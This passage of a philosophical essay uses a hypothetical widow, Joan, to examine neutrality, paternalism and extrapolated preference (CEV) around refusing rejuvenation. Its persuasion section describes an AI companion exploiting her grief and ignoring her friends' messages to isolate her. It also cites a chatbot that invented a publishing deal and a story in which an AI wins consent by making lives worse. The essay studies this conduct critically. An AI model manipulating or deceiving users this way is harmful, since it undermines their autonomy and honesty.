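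The two ministers disagree mostly about value, and neutrality was supposed to keep judgements about value out of politics. They would disagree less, though, if they considered people of different ages. A 20-year-old in a transformed society would have thousands of options without the parish, as Patten points out about large societies in general, but Joan can't start again so easily. So the most natural reading of Raz favours helping the parish only for as long as people like Joan depend on it. Raz himself might have hesitated to go even this far, because he thought political philosophy was valid only for conditions like those of its own time, and he wrote the essay in the early 1990s.

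Even if Joan's parish is vital to her, other people may not have to bear the burden of preserving it. Wall distinguishes between having an interest in an option and having a claim to it, and whether Joan has a claim depends on how much it would burden everyone else. He asks only that a society that lets the family farm disappear admit that it has put its economic interests ahead of some members' autonomy.

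### Is an old way of life an expensive taste?

Dworkin gave the best-known argument against making others pay. In 1981 he imagined people who need costly things, such as plovers' eggs and vintage claret, to be as satisfied as others are with cheaper food. If justice meant making everyone equally satisfied, these people would get more money than their neighbours, which seems unfair. Dworkin concluded that people should have equal resources and decide for themselves how to live on them. In his model, shipwrecked immigrants start with equal numbers of clamshells and bid for everything on the island. The price of a plot of land then reflects how much other people wanted it.

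According to Dworkin, if Joan's old life came to cost $100,000 a year more than her fair share, others would not owe her the difference. He made an exception for tastes that people wish they didn't have, such as a craving, which he treated as more like handicaps. That exception doesn't cover Joan, because she is glad to love her parish.

It seems harsh to call this an expensive taste. Joan's taste was for parish life, which was one of the cheapest pleasures available in 2025 and became expensive only when other people's wants changed. G. A. Cohen argued that a person's tastes can be expensive simply through bad luck, and that egalitarians should compensate people for bad luck. Dworkin would say that nobody has a right to other people's wants staying the same. His view is more convincing when applied to someone who starts to love a remote valley after land prices have risen than to a woman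 who has buried her husband there.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka objected to Dworkin on different grounds but kept most of his theory. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) he changed the island story. A large ship and a small one run aground, and the passengers send in their bids before landing, without knowing who else is bidding. They then discover that the two ships carry people of different cultures. The minority has to use some of its resources to maintain a society that uses its language and customs, while the majority has one without using any. This disadvantage comes from the minority's circumstances, not its choices, so even Dworkin has reason to correct it.

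The argument, then, is roughly this:

1. People can be free only if they have meaningful options.
2. Their culture supplies those options and makes them meaningful.
3. Members of a minority culture may have to pay to keep what others have without effort.
4. So fairness can require special help or protection for the minority, such as limits on who may buy its land.

In *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, Kymlicka credits Raz's essay with an important role in the debate that followed. Both hold that culture matters because of what it does for individuals.

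Kymlicka's argument suits an enclave better than a parish. He was thinking of whole cultures, such as those of indigenous peoples, with their own languages and institutions covering most of life, but Joan shares a language, a government and shops with the people who accepted the implants. If the unenhanced and the enhanced could one day barely understand each other's conversation, the unenhanced might well count as a culture in his sense. An unenhanced enclave that was losing its land to richer bidders would then have a good claim to protection.

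Kymlicka also distinguished between a culture's existence and its character at a particular time. French-speaking Quebec became much more secular in the 1960s because its members wanted something different, and it remained a culture that could offer them a choice. If Joan's fellow parishioners stop ageing and give up funeral teas, they change their community's character, and Kymlicka's argument gives her no claim against them. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* adds that people can fully evaluate their values only if they can compare them with those of other cultures. If so, a protected enclave should still let its members find out how the enhanced live.

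### Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick hoped to spare the state most decisions about whose way of life to support. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he argued that people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can form communities, persuade others to join them, and leave when they want. A community may be as strict or old-fashioned as its members like, as long as nobody is forced to belong.

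This idea has become popular among people who write about life after advanced AI. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) suggests that it may be the closest thing to a consensus on what a good future would look like, at least in a few communities concerned with AI and progress. Ramsahoye links it to the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for "viatopia", one aim of which is a society where many moral outlooks can flourish. Under such a scheme, Joan and her friends could found a village without implants, and her neighbours could found one where nobody died.

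The framework still needs an authority to stop one community from attacking or absorbing another, and to settle disputes, for instance over a factory that poisons the next village's river. The authority must also ensure that people can leave, though Chandran Kukathas and Susan Okin disagree about how much help people need to do so. It must also recognise some starting division of land and other resources, which will largely determine which communities can exist.

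Ramsahoye would enforce more than this. The proposal calls for containing cultures that try to spread everywhere, and suggests excluding or "even" eliminating them if defences against AI-driven persuasion fail. It also protects people's freedom to enter communities as well as to leave them. Free entry could destroy Joan's village, because if 500 rejuvenated people moved there for the quiet, the 80 founders would be a minority. But restricting entry is also dangerous. In a section of the article, Aaron Aggarwal points out that the measures that keep hostile influence out of a community can also trap its members and cut them off from other ideas.

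Ramsahoye also treats endless variety as a lesser moral catastrophe if no process ever selects the "most morally advanced" communities. Joan would have reason to worry about who would select them.

So the framework can't be neutral about everything. It rules out any way of life that requires everyone to take part, including a faith that punishes people for leaving it. It also rules out the ban on life extension that some of the French respondents wanted. And the framework favours communities whose members will stay when they are free to go. In Patten's terms, this may be neutral treatment, but it is not neutral in effect. Patten would accept some of this non-neutrality, since he thinks the state has no reason to be neutral towards views that deny others their self-determination.

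Joan may have a more practical objection. Nozick began with an imaginary model in which people can leave any association and start another. He argued that an association would then give each member no more than her presence was worth to the others, because otherwise they would do better without her. Joan is worth a lot to the parish, where she runs the rota. But once machines do the work, she may be worth almost nothing to anyone who could supply her village with a surgeon. Nozick's minimal state would not tax others to provide a surgeon, so she would be free to live in the old way only if she and her friends could afford it.

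### Asking an AI whether to be enhanced

People choosing between such lives would want advice, and much of it would probably come from AI systems. Rawls and Dworkin wrote about governments, but an AI system that advised most of a population on enhancement could influence people's choices at least as much as a subsidy.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be fully neutral. A moderate position is still a position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Human choices also shape the data and feedback that the systems learn from. Drawing on Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, they propose eight ways to approximate it. They designed these for political questions, but "should I be enhanced?" raises many of the same difficulties.

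The adviser could refuse to answer. Refusing is easy to understand and looks fair, but if nearly everyone in town has already accepted, it leaves Joan alone with the pressure of their example. The adviser could avoid the question by offering a related fact, such as that 98 per cent of local adults have had the treatment, though Fisher and colleagues warn that people may hear this as a recommendation. Setting out every reasonable view would inform her better, but somebody would have to decide which views were reasonable, and the answer might be too long to be much use. The adviser could also make a recommendation and state its bias. That is honest, though the paper cites evidence that biased models can still influence people who know about the bias.

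Other methods concern how a system behaves across many users. A system that gave everyone the same answer would have to ignore Joan's age and parish, which a good adviser should ask about. One that reflected each user's outlook would tell Joan to refuse and her ambitious nephew to accept, and neither would hear a serious objection. Developers could instead publish a description of the system's leanings.

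The last method is to have many advisers with different, publicly known leanings. This seems the most promising method for the choice about enhancement, since the parish could run its own adviser and Joan could put the same question to a clinic's. But it would work only if the advisers really differed, and Fisher and colleagues report that most models at the time shared a liberal bias.

They also tested several models, which newer ones have since replaced. On political opinion questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several reasonable views in 99.3 per cent of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21 per cent. The figures are rough because GPT-4o also did the grading, and human checkers agreed with its labels 75 per cent of the time. Still, the results suggest that developers can get a model to present several sides if they want to.

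Presenting several sides may not be enough. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that an AI system can give varied answers while fixing the categories it uses to compare them. In one project, residents and community groups suggested 634 concepts for judging public spaces, and workshops reduced these to six criteria. The trained model produced images that people preferred more often, but nobody could use it to express an idea that had already been dropped.

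An adviser on enhancement could make the same mistake by comparing Joan's options on health, memory and years of life, then listing arguments on both sides. It would treat her age as a defect from the start and have nowhere to record that she wants to grow old alongside her friends. Even the word "enhanced" suggests that the change is an improvement. Mushkani proposes giving the people affected some say over the categories. Here, that would mean asking parishes like Joan's, before anyone builds the adviser, what it should compare.

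## May people be transformed for their own good?

Even slanted advice leaves the decision with Joan. Suppose the town's health officer thinks leaving it with her is a mistake. He believes she is throwing away hundreds of good years out of habit and fear, and he could put the rejuvenation treatment in her flu jab without telling her. He would do it for her sake, not to save money or please her family.

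Philosophers call this paternalism. A standard definition comes from Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who is known for the clamshell auction). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, he suggests that one person acts paternalistically towards another when he interferes with her liberty or autonomy without her consent, and does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good.

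The flu jab meets all three conditions, but a government could force the treatment on Joan for reasons that don't meet them. Sandberg's health official, who wanted to cure disabled people to save money, was not a paternalist. Joan's daughter wouldn't be one either if she slipped the treatment into her mother's tea because she couldn't bear to lose her. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill thought that people who cause their families grief by living badly might deserve reproach, but that society could punish them only for breaking a definite duty, such as supporting their children. By that standard, the daughter may plead with Joan to take the treatment but may not give it to her without her consent.

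### Checking a choice and overriding it

Mill also gave the usual example of justified interference. In *On Liberty* he imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. If the bridge were merely risky, Mill would only warn the person crossing, unless that person was a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

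The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes his formula for the soft form, under which the state may prevent someone from harming himself only when his conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when the state has to step in briefly to find out whether it is. A hard paternalist would also protect competent adults from their fully voluntary choices. If a man knows that the bridge will collapse and wants to die, the soft paternalist lets him cross once he has made this clear, while the hard paternalist may still hold him back.

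A soft paternalist would ask whether Joan's refusal is fully voluntary. She might think that the treatment would keep her alive while she grew ever frailer, like Tithonus in the Greek myth. Her husband might have died only last month, or her priest might have threatened to refuse her a funeral. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg counted factual mistakes, unsuitable emotional states and pressure among the defects that make a choice less voluntary. But none of these would justify the flu jab. Joan has about 25 years to live, so there is plenty of time to correct her mistake or let her grieve, and then ask her again. If she understands the offer and still wants to grow old alongside her friends, the soft paternalist has no further reason to interfere.

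Some of this checking barely interferes with anyone. In an early essay, also called *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin discussed laws requiring lenders to tell borrowers the true rate of interest, and thought it an exaggeration to say that they reduce the borrower's liberty. A law requiring clinics to tell people what they were turning down would interfere about as little.

### Centuries of life at stake

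The argument for going further starts from how much a refuser stands to lose. One reader of the 2025 essay on a "Right to Normalcy" thought it terrible to let people give up most of the value of their future without some kind of consultation, because human brains and cultures did not develop to deal with a choice between 80 years of life and an unlimited number. The reader wanted education and opposed forcing bliss on everyone, but a hard paternalist could use the same reasoning to argue for compulsion.

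Suppose the treatment would give Joan 500 healthy years instead of 25, and that wearing a seat belt adds an average of two months to a driver's life. By refusing, Joan loses 475 years, which is 2,850 times as much as the driver loses by leaving the belt off. Many countries fine drivers for that, and one common justification is the driver's own good. If two months can justify a fine, it is hard to see why 475 years couldn't justify an injection. The full argument could go like this:

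1. A person's right to decide for herself protects an important interest, but an interference can set that interest back by a lot or by very little.
2. If an interference would set it back only a little and save her from an enormous loss, others may interfere.
3. A forced injection takes a minute and leaves Joan free to run her life afterwards.
4. Refusing would cost her centuries, and people are bad at judging quantities of that size.
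5. So others may inject her.

Arneson defends the first two steps, though he is writing about criminal law, not rejuvenation. He points out that every right has trivial instances; a right to property, for example, covers even a spare shirt button. In his view, someone who would never interfere with a person for her own good, however much she stood to lose, is guilty of "fanaticism". Shafer-Landau (2005) also doubts the absolute view, writing in *Liberalism and Paternalism* that Feinberg's case once convinced him but that he has become less sure.

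Arneson is probably right about this. If hiding Joan's car keys for an hour would keep her off an icy road and save her 475 years of life, it would be strange to insist on her right to the keys. But the third step of the argument is false. Although the injection takes only a minute, it determines whether she ages with her friends and whether any of them will be alive to bury her. Her plans for the rest of her life are largely about those things. Wearing a seat belt, by contrast, doesn't change a driver's plans. Rejuvenation would add centuries to Joan's life, which makes both the gain and the interference enormous.

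A hard paternalist might try to repair the argument by making the treatment reversible, but Joan could then start ageing again at once, and forcing her would have achieved nothing. The health officer would have to keep forcing her, or require a trial of perhaps five years and hope that she came to like it. A compulsory trial is probably the best proposal a hard paternalist can make, because it would give Joan the knowledge that L. A. Paul says she can't have beforehand. She would still lose something, since her friends would end the trial five years older and she would not. The same reasoning would support compulsory trials of parenthood or monastic life for people who are sure they would hate them. The officer could reply, correctly, that nobody loses 475 years by staying out of a monastery, but he would then be relying only on the size of the loss.

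Some evidence supports the fourth step. Most of the Singaporeans in the 2024 survey wanted to live no longer than 90 even with perfect health, which may show how poorly people cope with large numbers. But if people can't grasp 500 years, those who accept the treatment can't grasp it either, and neither can human officials. Bad judgement about large numbers is therefore a reason to help everybody think the choice through, not to overrule only the people who refuse.

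Feinberg had a better way to account for the size of a loss. He thought that a choice deserves protection if it is voluntary enough, and that it must be more voluntary when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse. A tattooist may need to know only that his customer is sober. Joan could lose more, which on this view justifies more care over whether she has understood. Before accepting her refusal, a doctor might ask her to meet a few rejuvenated widows and come back in a month.

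But there has to be a limit to the standard a person must meet to refuse. If it kept rising with the number of years at stake, no refusal would ever meet it, and soft paternalism would become hard paternalism. An ordinary 60-year-old must be able to meet the standard and still say no. People who accept a treatment that is hard to undo should have to meet the same standard.

The officer might also predict that Joan will thank him when she is 200. Arneson explains why this wouldn't make the interference soft. Young people may choose to smoke while knowing that older smokers tend to regret it, and their choice is still voluntary now. Joan's case is even less favourable to the officer, because the older smoker exists and has to live with the cough. If Joan refuses, there will never be a 200-year-old Joan to regret it. The Joan who might regret it is the one who is dying at 84, and she could be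 helped by keeping the offer open. (Whether anyone may act on what she would want after more reflection is a separate question about extrapolated preference.)

### Who knows what is good for Joan?

Mill thought that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and care more about how their lives go. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not apply to a particular person.

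A sufficiently capable AI would considerably weaken this argument. It might have read thirty years of Joan's letters and followed ten thousand similar widows through the treatment, so its prediction that she would be glad would rest on much more than a general presumption. Mill also claimed that the errors people make against advice matter far less than the evil of letting others constrain them. He was comparing two amounts of harm, at a time when ignoring good advice could shorten a life by a few decades at most. Anyone who opposes paternalism only because it usually does more harm than good should worry when the loss could be 475 years.

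But even an AI that knows Joan better than she knows herself may be run by people who care mainly about the hospital budget. Its predictions also have a limit. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that a system may estimate someone's future health or success but can't determine what it will mean to become the person who lives that future. Like the limit of other widows' testimony, this one matters more for treatments that alter character than for one that only stops ageing. In either case, the AI's knowledge is a good reason to advise her, but it could become a reason to overrule her only if she were unable to use the advice.

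Mill also argued, in the chapter on individuality in *On Liberty*, that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, her own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, even if it isn't the best in itself. This argument doesn't depend on who knows more, so it would still apply if an AI designed a better life for Joan.

Mill would not have admired Joan's parish, because he thought custom was everywhere an obstacle to human progress. He would have wanted to know whether she was refusing only because her friends were. But in a town where 9,800 of 10,000 adults have accepted, Joan is the eccentric, and Mill believed that merely refusing to conform did other people a service. He also saw that reformers might try to force improvements on people who didn't want them, and that defenders of liberty might then have to side temporarily with the opponents of improvement.

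Other philosophers think paternalism is wrong because it is insulting. In 2000 Seana Shiffrin argued that a paternalist puts his judgement in place of another person's, on a matter that is hers to decide, because he thinks his is better. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), held that a paternalist acts on a low opinion of someone's ability to run her own life, and so fails to treat her as an equal. These accounts cover some cases that Gerald Dworkin's definition handles badly. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that a daughter can manage money and so leaves her share to another child to use on her behalf. She had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that he has limited her liberty, but she still has reason to feel slighted, even if he was right about her.

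The health officer would insult Joan by overriding her choice, even if a machine judges better than every human being. Chess players don't mind hearing that a computer plays better than they do, but they would mind if an official started moving their pieces. The officer also treats Joan differently from the people who accept, because he lets their choices stand. It is less clear how much the insult should count against centuries of life, since most of those centuries would remain even if she were offended for a decade. Quong himself treats such an act as presumptively wrong, so stronger reasons can justify it.

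### Leaving the offer open

The officer has assumed that he must choose between injecting Joan now and losing her. He could instead make her a standing offer, which stays open so that she can refuse it today and accept it later. Imagine 1,000 refusers like her. Each has 25 years to live and a 3 per cent chance each year of changing her mind, and the treatment works at any age. A single offer reaches none of them, because they have all refused it. If the offer stays open, the chance that a given person refuses in all 25 years is 0.97 to the power 25, or about 47 per cent. The share who accept at some point is

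1 − 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.53.

About 30 of them accept in the first year, 263 have accepted by the end of the tenth, and 533 by the end of the twenty-fifth. The other 467 die without the treatment.

Nobody knows the rate at which people would change their minds, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1 per cent a year, the offer reaches 22 per cent of refusers, and at 10 per cent it reaches 93 per cent. The result also depends on whether all refusers are equally likely to change their minds. If half of them never would and the other half had a 6 per cent chance each year, the average would still start at 3 per cent, but the offer would reach only 39 per cent.

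On the original figures, injecting all 1,000 people at the start would override 533 who would eventually have agreed. Even someone who approves of hard paternalism therefore has a strong objection to using force early. But waiting carries some risk, because a few people will die suddenly in the year before they would have agreed.

The conflict is over the other 467. Some of them would have accepted in a twenty-sixth year, and some were probably making a mistake that nobody managed to correct. Others understood the offer and never wanted it. A hard paternalist has to be willing to treat this last group by force, while his opponents have to be willing to let them die, although all 467 together could lose roughly 222,000 years of life. People who believe in a right to refuse should admit that this is a very great loss. But someone who has turned down the same offer every year for 25 years has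 given about the best possible evidence of a settled will, and it is hard to see what further check would justify overruling her.

### Choices nobody can undo

The hard paternalist has another argument, because Joan can't accept the offer once she is dead. Mill thought that the law should not enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery. We normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but this choice gives up all later liberty. Gerald Dworkin, whom Sneddon quotes on the passage, took the main point to be that people should remain free to make future choices. Death also ends a person's ability to choose, so if society may stop Joan from selling herself, perhaps it may stop her from dying of old age.

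But a slavery contract would bind a man from the day he signed it, whereas Joan can refuse this year and accept next year. A pledge to the parish never to be rejuvenated would be a closer comparison. Mill's reasoning implies that no court should hold her to such a pledge, and he thought that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any promise that isn't about money. He also thought that withdrawing could raise moral questions. If Joan's friend Ruth had refused the treatment so that the two of them could grow old together, Joan would have to take that seriously before accepting.

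Mill also asked only that the law not enforce the slavery contract. He didn't propose to seize a man who chose to keep working for his master. Declining to enforce a promise is much milder than putting something into a person's body against her will.

Mill's reasoning is stronger against some kinds of enhancement. When someone stays in a situation she is free to leave, her staying is some evidence that it suits her. Mill pointed out that a slave's staying is no such evidence, because he can't leave. Suppose an irreversible implant made Joan cheerful and obedient. Her contentment would be no evidence that the implant had been good for her. Most irreversible enhancements aren't like this. One that doubled her memory, for example, would probably give her more choices. Having children is irreversible too, and hardly anyone wants the law to prevent it. So Mill's reasoning supports a ban only on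 changes that damage a person's ability to choose.

Feinberg was more permissive. According to Arneson, he thought a person may give up some or all of her future freedom if her decision is voluntary enough. He would have set a high standard of voluntariness for accepting the obedience implant, but he couldn't have ruled it out in principle. Readers who find that hard to believe will prefer Mill's view. They can still reject forced rejuvenation, because it does something to Joan, whereas banning the implant only stops a clinic from doing something to her.

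Gerald Dworkin's early position, as Arneson summarises it, is that restrictions on liberty may be justified if they improve a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life. An official might use this to defend a compulsory implant, on the grounds that Joan would reason better with it. But if the implant also changed what she cared about, as Nicholas Agar fears radical enhancement would, she would be using her better reasoning to pursue aims that were not her own.

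### When persuasion becomes interference

The health officer could use a gentler method than forced injection and charge refusers $5,000 a year to encourage them to accept. Mill thought that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to get differed only in degree from banning it, and he would presumably have said the same about this charge. Feinberg aimed his objections at criminal law and accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Joan has a small income, so the charge might leave her little real choice.

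The officer could also have an AI system talk to Joan. Under Mill's principles, others may offer her advice, and even press it on her, as long as she is the final judge. Mill hesitated only over people who make a living from their advice, such as the keepers of gambling houses. He didn't decide whether the state could ban such houses, but he thought it could restrict drink sellers because they profit from drunkenness. A clinic that earned $20,000 each time someone accepted would have a similar interest, so a follower of Mill could support restrictions on its AI's sales talk.

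Mill was thinking of persuasion by neighbours and tradesmen, who eventually tire and stop. Suppose an AI companion talks to Joan every evening and raises her chance of changing her mind from 3 to 20 per cent a year. Over 25 years, 99.6 per cent of people like her would accept (1 − 0.80²⁵), leaving about four of the 1,000 who still refused. The officer would get almost everything he wanted from the flu jab without forcing anyone.

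Whether this counts as interference depends on how the companion does it. *Internal and External Paternalism* adopts a definition of paternalism that covers interference with a person's decision-making as well as her liberty, so some persuasion can qualify. Telling Joan about a trial that found the treatment safe helps her decide. But if the companion learns that she gives way most easily on the anniversary of her husband's death, and always raises the subject then, it is exploiting her grief.

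Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a useful test. An influence limits someone's autonomy if, once she knew about it, she would reject it and it would stop working. The anniversary trick would probably fail this test. The test isn't perfect, because some influences still work after people know about them. In a study of end-of-life care, researchers told people they had set a default option because defaults are usually effective, and the default worked just as well. People are also poor judges of manipulation by their own side. In experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum, left-wing and right-wing respondents tended to accept nudges that served their own politics and to oppose the same nudges when they served the other side's. Someone who thinks rejuvenation is wonderful will probably see little wrong with the companion's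 campaign, and the parish may feel the same about its priest's.

Ji adds a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person can opt for a new life by facing the choice as her own, drift into it through inertia, or convert, which on Ji's account means that someone coerces her into new values. Ji argues that AI systems can move people towards drift or conversion while they still appear to be opting. His examples include a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months a chatbot praised the poems and promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract, and he prepared for a signing meeting that the chatbot had made up. Ji calls the case extreme, and it is little evidence of how often such things happen. But the chatbot changed the man's plans without force, and apparently without anyone intending it.

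A system that did intend it could do far more. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, an online story from 2012, an AI may upload people only with their consent, which it gets from nearly everyone on Earth, partly by making their lives outside the simulation worse. Joan's companion could do something similar on a small scale by leaving her friends' messages unanswered until she felt lonely enough to agree. She might mean it when she said yes, but the companion would have interfered with her choice as surely as the officer would have with his flu jab. It would also be interfering, though more honestly, if she asked it to drop the subject and it brought the matter up again every evening, because she can't easily walk away from a companion in her own home.

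## What do theories of extrapolated preference say about refusing change?

The arguments about paternalism were about the refusal Joan gives now. Some philosophers think that what is good for her depends instead on her extrapolated preference, roughly what she would want if she were better informed. Yudkowsky would have an AI consult this preference too. A better-informed Joan might well take the treatment herself, but she wouldn't necessarily want it for the actual Joan. Yudkowsky's proposal also originally included rules that favour people who refuse.

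### A better-informed self as an adviser

People often want things only because they have made a mistake. Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) opens with examples such as a thirsty person who would stop wanting the drink in front of him if he learnt it was poison. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting what they would enjoy, such as a fruit they have never tasted.

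In 1979, the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly pictures the facts relevant to a desire, and nobody tries to influence her with praise or blame. If the desire survives, it is rational. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after such therapy. If Joan refuses treatment because a hospital terrified her when she was five, her refusal might not survive the test. Her wish to be buried beside her husband probably would, since it doesn't seem to rest on a mistake.

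On the simplest theory of extrapolated preference, something is good for Joan if a fully informed Joan would want it for herself. This fails even in trivial cases. Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, a pseudonymous co-author, give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows, so she wouldn't want to.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoided this problem by changing the question. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his definition. We take an actual person, A, and give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination. We also give him full knowledge of his own body, mind, circumstances and history, and of the laws that govern them, and we remove every defect in his reasoning about how to get what he wants. Railton calls the result A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want,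 or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. So, roughly:

X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want X, were A+ in A's actual position.

Railton calls such desires objective interests. According to Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Railton thinks natural facts determine these interests independently of anyone's opinion, so Joan can be wrong about her own good.

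On this definition, becoming Joan+ need not be good for Joan. Joan+ understands all of medicine and might spend her evenings on eleven-dimensional geometry, but Joan's good depends on what Joan+ would want for a woman without that knowledge or those abilities. Joan can take her advice without having any reason to become her, just as a patient can with a cardiologist. Similarly, if a labourer's fully informed self loves mathematics, it doesn't follow that the labourer should take it up, because he might hate it.

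But Joan+ could want Joan to accept rejuvenation. She might see that Joan would love another fifty years with her grandchildren and would soon stop missing the friends who grew old without her. If she saw instead that Joan would spend those years grieving for them, she would want Joan to refuse. Railton's theory gives no special weight to Joan's present refusal or to the treatment being an improvement by some general standard. Joan+ may well approve of the treatment for Joan's nephew and advise Joan against it.

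Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, considers four readings of Railton's theory and rejects the first three. The difficulty is that Joan+, the fully informed version of Joan, can't reasonably want Joan to want something that it would be irrational for Joan to want. Joan must be able to acquire the desire rationally, so Joan+ can give only advice she could support with information she could reliably convey to Joan. This matters most for cognitive enhancement. If Joan+ could tell Joan nothing that would give her good reason to want an implant, then Joan+ can't reasonably want her to want one, even if enhanced life is splendid.

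David Lewis, another American philosopher, published a related account in 1989. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* lists it among theories that base a person's good on her desires. Lewis thought that to value something is to want to want it, and that something is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as we could. On nights when her hip hurts, Joan may want the treatment and wish that she didn't. An adviser who looked only at what she sought on those nights would miss that second wish. Lewis would ask whether the wish would survive if she vividly imagined being a healthy woman of 140.

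### Fred, the diamond and coherent extrapolated volition

These philosophers wanted to know what makes something good for a person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) took up the more practical question of what to have a superintelligent AI do once somebody knows how to build one safely. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that one, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

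Yudkowsky suggests that someone who wanted to help Fred could advise him to ask for box B, open both boxes for him, hand him box B, destroy box A, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he learns to be careful. He doesn't say which is best. In Joan's case, these options would be very different policies. Advising Fred is like giving her a leaflet about the treatment, while moving the diamond is more like hiding the treatment in her flu jab.

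Fred's case is easy because a Fred who knew where the diamond was would be almost exactly like the actual Fred. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extrapolates much further. An AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed and work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and, in Yudkowsky's words, "had grown up farther together". It would act where the resulting wishes agreed.

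Knowing more would correct any mistakes Joan has made about the treatment, but it might also change her religion. Suppose she is content to die because she expects to see her husband again, and the AI concludes that there is no afterlife. Yudkowsky discusses something similar when Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who doesn't hate anyone. An extrapolated Fred no longer believes in celestial beings, but his wish to be free of hatred survives and grows stronger. Joan's wish to grow old among people who will sing at her funeral might survive in the same way. But it might not, and a believer could reasonably object to an extrapolation that began by removing her faith. (Yudkowsky thinks that if a religion is true, the extrapolation would find this out.)

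Thinking faster means reaching the conclusions one would reach with more time or intelligence. Yudkowsky imagines someone who has an elaborate plan for getting a banana but would prefer a simpler plan after another week's thought. Similarly, Joan may think she must choose between the treatment and her parish, when with more thought she would find a way to have both.

Yudkowsky includes the condition about the people we wished we were because people want things that they wish they didn't want. In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve and believes he is doing it to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred wishes he had less hatred, and if he did, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Under the same condition, Joan's extrapolated self might accept the treatment if she wishes she were less timid, or refuse it more firmly than she does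 if she wishes she were more devout.

Growing up together means that the AI should model Joan's conversations with her neighbours, nearly all of whom have accepted, and not only what she would conclude alone. The neighbours might persuade her with good arguments or just wear her down. Yudkowsky allows that some social influences, such as the most appealing trashy television, may not be worth extrapolating, but it's unclear whether the example set by 9,800 neighbours is a good influence or a bad one.

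Finally, the AI should extrapolate people in the way they would want. It should check whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before it works out what that volition favours. It should ignore what Joan would wish for after an implant had changed her character if she would not want those wishes counted. This clause gives people who refuse change some control over which better-informed version of themselves an AI relies on.

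### How far away is the Joan who would accept?

Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how much an extrapolation should count, including spread and muddle. Spread is high when a person's volition is unpredictable, as it would be if Joan were about equally likely to accept or refuse after further thought. Muddle is the amount of contradiction in what a person wants. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Joan would be muddled if she resented both being kept alive and being allowed to die.

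Distance measures how hard it would be to explain someone's volition to her present self, and how firm the steps are from one to the other. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, after which it would seem overwhelmingly obvious. At a long distance, her present self couldn't understand the volition at all, even well enough to find it outrageous or annoying.

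He then proposed that an AI should need less agreement among extrapolated wishes to prevent something (a "no") than to bring about a specific future (a "yes"), and that distance, spread and muddle should weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose, in his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant selves would place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't comprehend. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, though it may not be a good enough reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

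Suppose Joan refuses the treatment because she thinks it means six months in hospital, when it takes an afternoon. If she would agree as soon as she heard this, her acceptance is at a short distance, and the AI could treat it almost like a request. It should presumably still tell her first, since that takes almost no effort. If she hears the facts and still refuses, her acceptance wasn't at a short distance. Yudkowsky thinks that between human beings her refusal should then be final, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and too eager to run each other's lives. But he adds that an AI calls for different precautions.

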